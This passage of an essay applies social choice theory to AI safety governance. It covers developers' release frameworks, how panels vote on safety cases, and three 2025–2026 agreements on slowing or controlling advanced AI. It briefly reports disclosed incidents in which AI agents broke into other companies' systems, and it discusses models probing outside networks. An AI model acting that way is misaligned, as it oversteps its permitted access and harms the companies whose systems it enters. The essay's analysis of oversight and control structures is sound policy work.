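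Averaging the members' estimates and limits with the same weights never overrules a unanimous vote in a single choice like this. If every member's estimate is above their own limit, the average estimate is above the average limit. This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, which concerns a group that has to rank many different options.

It isn't clear that the reviewers' limits should count at all, though. Ada's estimate draws on her expertise, but her limit expresses how she weighs a model's benefits against its dangers, and scientists have no special authority on that. A government could set the limit and ask the panel only for estimates. With the panel's average of 7%, the model would run under a limit of 10% and stop under a limit of 5%. Someone who sees only a two-to-one vote can't tell whether the reviewers disagree about the model or about how cautious to be.

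### How developers' safety frameworks decide

Several AI companies have published frameworks that set out when they will hold a model back, and they revise these frameworks often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 all made release depend on the answers to two questions much like those in the panel's charter.

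| | Has the model reached a dangerous level of capability? | Are the safeguards good enough? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capabilities report | Safeguards report | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic | Capability report | Safeguards report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Tests against set capability levels | Safety case | A corporate governance body |

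OpenAI's version applied these questions to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. That gives six reasons in three pairs, as in the case where three reviewers each feared a different area. By Nehring's theorem, a committee that voted on the six reasons separately would sometimes release a model that all its members wanted to hold back, or hold back one that they all wanted to release.

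OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this by giving the final say to one or two senior people, who can consider the whole case at once. In List and Pettit's terms, they gave up anonymity, as companies commonly do. The drawback is that the decision depends heavily on those people's judgment and incentives.

A company that assigns each question to a separate team can also reach a decision that no team supports. Suppose the capabilities team thinks a model is dangerous but well safeguarded, while the safeguards team thinks the safeguards are weak but the model is harmless. If each team decides the question it specializes in, the company halts a model that neither team would halt. Nehring proved that such a conflict is always possible when separate groups of experts decide different reasons. The specialists may still be right about their own questions, so the remedy is to ask each team about the whole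 decision as well, and to find out why the answers differ.

In practice, the answer to the first question may be neither yes nor no. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability, though it had not determined that the model had. Leaving the question open gives up the requirement that a group accept either each claim or its negation. Anthropic's approach also makes the stricter safeguards the default when the capability is in doubt.

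A safety case, the document that Google DeepMind's framework asked for, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It holds only if every essential step holds, so voting on the steps creates a new risk. If three reviewers each find a fatal flaw in a different step, each of those steps still passes by two votes to one, and the panel approves a case that all three consider unsound. By Nehring's result for charters with several requirements, a ten-step case avoids this only if each step must win more than 90% of the votes. On a panel of ten or fewer, one objection to any step then blocks approval.

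## Public agreements to slow or restrict AI

People who sign a public statement usually leave only their names, so it is harder to find out why they agree than it is with members of a safety panel, who can explain their votes to one another. Three public agreements on AI, published between October 2025 and September 2026, brought together people who disagree about how dangerous AI is and what they want from it.

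The no-betting criterion suggests treating the signatories' agreement as genuine if some shared forecast would lead all of them to sign, and as spurious unanimity, like the launch vote, if none would. Often the signatories haven't said enough in public for anyone to tell which it is.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to ban work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public clearly supports it, which the statement calls "strong public buy-in". They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

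Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed an open letter calling for a ban on AI superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The letter had over 50,000 signatures within weeks and has since passed 70,000. The United States has not adopted the ban, and AI companies have kept releasing more capable models.

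The statement's introduction lists fears including human extinction, economic obsolescence, threats to national security, and the loss of freedom and dignity. Some signatories gave their own reasons in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Prince Harry wrote that AI should serve humanity, which is a claim about values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell relied mainly on a belief about risk, describing the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, given that AI developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction.

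These reasons are different but compatible. Someone who signed because she fears extinction could learn that mass unemployment is the more likely danger and still want to stop the race.

The two conditions could hide a sharper disagreement. Suppose Leah wants superintelligence as soon as it is safe and thinks there is an 80% chance that the world will eventually meet both conditions. Victor never wants it and puts that chance at 10%. Both judge the prohibition against an unrestricted race, to which they assign a utility of 0.

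| | Leah | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the prohibition will end | 80% | 10% |
| Utility of a prohibition that ends | 8 | 2 |
| Utility of a prohibition that never ends | −5 | 9 |
| Expected utility of the prohibition | 5.4 | 8.3 |

Both sign, although each hopes for the ending that the other likes less. If Leah accepted Victor's forecast, her expected utility would fall to −3.7 and she would withdraw. Victor would sign whatever the forecast, because he thinks a late and careful superintelligence is better than a rushed one. Both would sign at any credence above about 38% that the prohibition will end. Their utilities also add up to more than 0 in both cases, so the prohibition, unlike the launch, is better for the pair than the race.

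By this check, at least the signatories who have given reasons like these seem to genuinely agree on not racing ahead now. Mongin's standard is stricter, because he thought a group should follow its members only when they agree on their reasons too. It is impossible to tell from a list of names whether the signatories agree about ending the prohibition.

### Scientists for the facts, the public for the values

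Under the two conditions, scientists judge whether superintelligence would be safe, and the public judges whether it is worth having. This division is attractive because people have more authority over their own values than over the facts.

If a government took its probabilities only from scientists and its utilities only from the public, Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem about combining beliefs and values separately would apply. Such a procedure can choose one option even when everyone prefers another.

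Suppose everyone values keeping the prohibition at 0. The scientists think a safe superintelligence is likely but would slightly dislike living with it. The public would love to have one but thinks a catastrophe is likely.

| | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that lifting the prohibition leads to catastrophe | 2% | 30% |
| Utility of a safe superintelligence | −1 | 10 |
| Utility of a catastrophe | −100 | −100 |
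| Expected utility of lifting the prohibition | −2.98 | −23 |

Both groups want to keep the prohibition. But with the scientists' 2% probability and the public's utilities, lifting it has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8, so the government lifts it.

The signatories asked for something slightly different, because people decide whether to give their "buy-in" using their own beliefs as well as their own values. In the example, a public that fears a 30% chance of catastrophe would refuse consent, and under the statement's wording the prohibition would stay for as long as the public refused.

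The same wording can block a change that everyone wants. Suppose scientists and the public all put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and have the public's utilities from the table. Each of them then values lifting the prohibition at 4.5, perhaps because they expect cures for diseases. But few scientists would say that something with a 5% chance of catastrophe "will be done safely", so the scientific condition fails. A defender of the wording could reply that future generations, who have no vote, would also bear the loss, which is a good reason to require more than the consent of people alive today.

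The scientific condition also involves a value judgment about how small a risk must be to count as safe. As with the safety panel, a clean division between facts and values would have the public set that limit and scientists only estimate the risk.

The statement sets no threshold for the scientific consensus or public consent that would end the prohibition, and it names no one to judge whether either has been reached. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers' polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. The polling measured opinion on the prohibition but did not establish what would count as consent to end it. The second International AI Safety Report acknowledged that experts are far from agreeing about loss of control. The prohibition would continue until they agree, so a fairly small group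 of worried scientists could keep it in place.

### An option to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to Willison, the count later reached 1,324 and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

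According to the letter, the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody can predict exactly how much that would speed up progress. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

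People with very different forecasts can sensibly agree on an option. Suppose the tools cost 1 to build and would save 50 if a danger called for a slowdown. Someone who puts the chance of such a danger at 5% expects a gain of 1.5, and someone who puts it at 60% expects a gain of 29. Anyone who puts it above 2% expects a gain from building them, so this agreement does not depend on people disagreeing about the facts.

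Rival companies could also want the tools for opposite reasons. A leading company might expect a slowdown to keep it ahead, while a company behind might expect it to provide time to catch up. Both could support the letter as written, though at least one of them would be wrong about the slowdown's effect.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, and that OpenAI helped shape the wording. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing AI as models become more capable "is in everyone's interest". If each company wants to slow down only if the others do, a shared tool solves a problem they all have, and they agree as genuinely as the parties to a contract do.

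In September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress in what AI models can do, in a line quoted in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, that Altman promised to match this, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

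AI company leaders disagreed about whether to use the option to slow down. Although some Meta employees had signed the July letter, their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his argument that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". Zuckerberg and Amodei may want equally safe models, but on the record they hold different beliefs about whether companies will be careful enough without coordination.

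The July letter therefore looks like a genuine agreement to build the tools. We can't judge whether its signatories agree about when to use the tools, because they never had to say.

### Six companies and four layers of control

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Other executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

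The accord is one page long and begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
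- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that there are no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a December 3 meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027.

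The signatories gave very different accounts of the danger. Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein* quotes Huang as saying that safety is "an engineering problem" and that companies should hold back products they aren't confident about. He saw no need for new laws. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Musk's post after the signing contained only the words "Super Intelligence" and a link.

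Here are some of the reasons given for the three agreements, or by people who signed them:

| | What they signed | Stated reason | Belief or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince Harry | Statement | AI should serve humanity | Value |
| Stuart Russell | Statement | Developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction | Belief |
| Dario Amodei | Letter and accord | There is a 25% chance of a very bad result | Belief |
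| Mark Zuckerberg | Accord | Companies face "significant liability" and so have reason to be careful | Belief |
| Jensen Huang | Accord | Safety is an engineering problem that companies can solve by testing | Belief |

Most of these are beliefs. Nobody in the table says how much risk they would accept for the benefits of AI, so an outsider can't tell whether they would still agree if they shared one forecast. Amodei's 25% doesn't determine what he should do. Someone with the same credence who thought an authoritarian government would otherwise build the most powerful AI might want to keep developing AI, and Amodei has warned of that danger too.

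The promise of controls and audits probably reflects genuine agreement. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents in the months before the accord, some involving AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. People who see these incidents as engineering faults and people who see them as early signs of catastrophe both have reason to want monitoring.

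Amodei and Huang may disagree about the accord's purpose. Amodei has pushed for government rules, and Huang has opposed new laws. If Amodei signed because he expected the four layers to become law, and Huang because he expected them to make a law unnecessary, their agreement has the same structure as the launch vote in this respect. Their comments show what they want from the government but not what they expected the accord to lead to, so it is impossible to judge whether their expectations differed.

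### Agreeing without agreeing on why

People often support the same rules for different reasons, and several writers think this is a strength. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such arrangements incompletely theorized agreements in a 1995 article. In his example, three people support a law protecting endangered species. One thinks we have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can pass the law without settling who is right. Judges on the same court often agree that a defendant should win while disagreeing about legal theory.

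Sunstein thought that agreeing on particular cases without agreeing on the underlying principles saves time and lets people who lose an argument keep their deepest convictions. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, for example, would be unlikely to sign anything together if they first had to agree on a philosophy. Sunstein also described the opposite, in which people accept an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. The Statement on Superintelligence is closer to this second kind, because its signatories can all accept the word "safely" without saying what it means. The accord's call for an external auditor is more concrete, though much of the detail is still missing.

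The philosopher John Rawls developed a related idea, the overlapping consensus. People in a free society who hold different religious and moral views may all support the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons from their own view. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, in which each side accepts the terms only because it isn't strong enough to impose its own. His example of a truce was the religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. People in an overlapping consensus keep to the terms even if the balance of power shifts in their favor, which would end a truce.

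Rawls drew his contrast for constitutions, but it also gives a good test for AI companies. A company that supports a coordinated slowdown only while it is behind has agreed to a truce, but its commitment is sturdier if it would still support one after taking a clear lead. No company has yet had to show which kind of support it offers.

A third defense comes from Mongin himself, who distinguished the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty. The Pareto principle makes the better option depend on what people prefer. Democratic sovereignty concerns who has the right to decide, and holds that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. Mongin thought that agreement for opposed reasons probably creates a difficulty for democracy, "but not to the point of calling democratic sovereignty into question". He added that the issue in real politics is spurious majorities,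 which are familiar from the history of Western democracies.

If a legislature prohibited superintelligence, the law would therefore be legitimate even if its supporters had voted for it for incompatible reasons, though their votes would not show that the prohibition was a good idea. This also suggests a better reading of the public buy-in condition, in which the public could be giving its permission instead of supplying utilities for someone else's calculation. A person can refuse permission without justifying the refusal.

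This defense doesn't yet apply to any of the three agreements. The people who signed the statement aren't an electorate, and the employees who signed the July letter were only asking for public action. An elected president signed the accord, but it is voluntary and no legislature voted on it. Congress could give the four layers an authority that six executives can't by turning them into law.

### When evidence arrives or someone has to interpret the words

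Agreement without shared reasons is weak because people respond differently to the same news. Suppose researchers showed that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence controllable. Leah, who signed because she expected the prohibition to end, would want to withdraw, while Victor would be more satisfied. If the researchers found a reliable method of control instead, Leah would ask to lift the prohibition and Victor would look for a reason to keep it. Neither would be acting in bad faith, because they agreed to a prohibition but never agreed on when it should end.

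That doesn't always end an agreement. People who support an endangered species law only for the sake of medicine may lose interest if chemists learn to design every drug from scratch, but the other supporters can keep the law in place. An agreement that people support for many independent reasons can be sturdier than one whose supporters all rely on a single forecast. The danger is greatest when an agreement depends on a few particular parties. Losing 1,000 signatories would hardly matter to the statement, but a coordinated slowdown could collapse if one leading company left.

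The disagreement can also be about wording. In July, signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone. Later Altman, whose company had endorsed their letter, criticized companies that say they will be responsible only if others are. "There should be no qualifier on that," he said. Both positions can hold if a company should do its best alone and would do better with help. But a company could quote the signatories to justify continuing, while a critic who wanted it to stop could quote Altman.

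In the 2025 statement, "superintelligence" means AI that surpasses all humans at nearly everything. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord uses the word for AI in general, because Trump prefers that name for the technology. He ordered federal agencies to use it and to propose an official definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A bill that copied the statement's wording but used "superintelligence" in the government's sense could prohibit all AI, though the statement's organizers support AI tools that would help solve pressing problems.

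The accord shows how quickly interpretation can change a commitment. In September, the companies promised to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". When the White House described the December meeting, it referred to access "in unexpected ways". If a company knows from testing that its model sometimes probes outside networks, another probe would be unintended but not unexpected, so it would break the September promise but not the December version. The White House also said that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. These may be loose summaries rather than deliberate changes, but no court or regulator is responsible for deciding which wording applies.

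Trump compared the accord to a constitution. People who disagree about almost everything can share a constitution partly because they have courts to interpret it and a procedure for amending it. The companies that signed the accord will write the standards themselves, and the text doesn't specify who chooses the auditors. If an auditor and a company disagree about whether a model behaved "as intended", the company's own board committee must settle it. The signatories could reduce the problem by naming an outside arbiter now, while none of them knows whose model will be disputed first.
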